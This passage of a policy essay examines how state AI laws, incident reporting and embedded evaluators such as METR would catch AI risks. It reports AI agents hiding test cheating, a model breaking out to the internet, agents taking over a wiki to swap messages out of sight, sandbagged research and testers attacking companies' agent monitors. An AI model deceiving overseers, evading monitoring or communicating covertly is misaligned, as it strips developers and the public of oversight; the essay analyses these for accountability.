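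| Feature | Break-in | Slightly off-target decisions | Good behaviour only in tests | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim | Partial. A company or a lone developer, with modest losses. | Missing. The losers don't know. | Missing | Missing. Everyone, a little. |
| Identifiable culprit | Present | Partial. Developer, buyer and user can blame one another. | Present. The developer trained it. | Missing |
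| Short causal chain | Present | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Datable event | Present | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Organised claimants | Partial | Missing | Partial. Researchers and evaluators. | Partial. Unions defend jobs, one industry at a time. |
| Legal hook | Present. Laws on computer access. | Partial. Discrimination law covers some cases. | Partial. Rules on frontier AI. | Missing. Tax and labour law cover fragments. |

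The scores don't measure danger, but they do suggest that lawmakers will hear mostly about break-ins.

### What the state laws would catch

Governments can't wait for claimants to complain about risks that no single event reveals, so they have to ask companies for information. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. California and New York require large developers to publish safety plans, called frameworks. New York's requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

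| Device | What triggers it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | The developer's size. The developer then chooses its own thresholds. | Risks the developer leaves out |
| Incident report, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | The developer learns of a serious incident | Small errors, and anything nobody looked for |
| Whistleblower protection in California | An employee's worry | Problems that employees don't notice either |
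| Annual audit in Illinois from 2028 | The calendar | Risks that nobody has a standard for |
| Evaluators inside the company | A contract, and then the evaluators' own questions | Whatever the company won't show, and most effects outside it |

The definitions in these laws matter more than the deadlines. California's law covers a catastrophic risk only if "a single incident" would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so it excludes gradual disempowerment.

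California requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This is the closest the law comes to covering a model that behaves well only in tests. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and someone has to detect it. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face breach would have qualified, since it began in a test but the agents tried to hide their cheating.

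The reporting deadline also starts only when a company discovers an incident. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and missed it, then found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. When discovery takes seven months, it hardly matters whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days. Companies also don't always publish what they know. Moody (2026) writes that OpenAI seems to have known for months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to swap messages, but didn't disclose it.

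Safety frameworks have a different weakness. A company that can be fined for breaking its published promises has a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding commitments on how it uses models internally. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Wanting flexibility is reasonable when the science changes every few months, but a model that sandbags research would do its damage when a company uses it internally.

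An audit needs an agreed standard, and there isn't one yet for loss of control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra thinks talk of verification is premature. On that view, an Illinois auditor in 2028 may be able to confirm that a company followed its procedures without learning whether the procedures work.

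### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies have started giving outsiders access voluntarily. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic said it was giving a team from METR access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment, a place to work and the use of internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators can examine the evidence on the public's behalf.

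In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

A reporting rule applies only after an incident, but evaluators can test a safeguard before anything defeats it. METR's *Updates* list two three-week exercises in 2026 in which testers attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

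METR's review of Anthropic's August report shows that an evaluator can add a lot but offer little certainty. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low". On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

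METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the models' limited ability is what keeps the risk low, the risk will rise as they improve, and Anthropic's methods may not detect the rise.

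METR wrote that review from Anthropic's internal report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it and did neither. In November, METR followed with a more ambitious assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and had much more access. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one.

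In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. This triggered no warning, because whether the models had crossed the threshold was a matter of judgement. Anthropic had also revised the threshold since its previous risk report.

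Critics doubt that such evaluators are independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that its staff have close social ties to AI companies, and it works from a building that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that METR would have to recuse itself under the standards accountants must meet. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examination, but bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't make them leave.

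METR's own account of its earlier work partly supports the critics. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four companies, the evaluators say they sometimes held back an unflattering claim when it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. They also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and call for clearer disclosure standards. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the pilot, adds that indirect undermining of human control was out of scope. An examiner who wanted to please the companies probably would not have published the October verdict, so the criticism applies more to the arrangement than to the evaluators. The public would be better protected if the law, rather than the company being examined, guaranteed evaluators' access.

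### Preparing for the last break-in

Some critics think that laws and safety work shaped by a visible event will misdirect effort. Anthropic's response to its own incidents is an example. After finding the January break-in, it used software to search about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found no other cases as serious. The search for another break-in was extensive, but it could not have found a model that gave slightly worse research advice, because that would not show up as a sign of internet access. The search also relied on a Claude model to judge other Claude models.

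A legislature can make the same mistake with more lasting effects. If a statute bases its definition of an incident on the most recent one, companies will hire people to prevent that kind of incident and lawyers to show that other problems fall outside the definition. Engineers who spend a year sealing test environments will have less time to work on evaluation awareness.

Casper and colleagues argue that process rules build a record for later laws, and their argument applies even to a narrow reporting duty. A published report can also reveal a failure that had no known victim. Anthropic's August report disclosed that for eleven months its filters against bioweapons had not run on about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors. This failure concerned misuse, not alignment, but no incident report would have mentioned it, because nobody knew of any harm.

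The reply is convincing for failures that a company could record if asked. A state could require developers to report how often their models behave differently when they recognise a test, or to publish the rate of unmentioned shortcuts beside the rate of mentioned ones, as Google did. It could also ask for near misses, which aviation collects but incident trackers built from news reports rarely include. Cotra argues more broadly for publishing the evidence itself, so that rival companies can copy what works and outside scientists can check whether an evaluator reached a sensible conclusion. Publishing it would also expose evaluators who were too friendly to the companies.

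The case for incident reporting is weaker if the reports stay secret or their categories never change. California exempts its incident reports from public-records requests and publishes only anonymised summaries, which protects security but keeps outsiders from noticing what the form omits. Legislators would need to revise the form regularly, even in years without a dramatic event.

No developer holds the evidence on gradual disempowerment, so even well-designed state reporting requirements for AI companies would miss it. Kulveit and colleagues call for attempts to estimate how much influence people have already lost. Governments could begin with figures they know how to collect. Statistical agencies already track the share of national income that goes to workers, and a ministry that uses AI to advise its staff could count how often staff overrule its advice. It would be inexpensive to start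 counting now, because the record would be very hard to reconstruct later.
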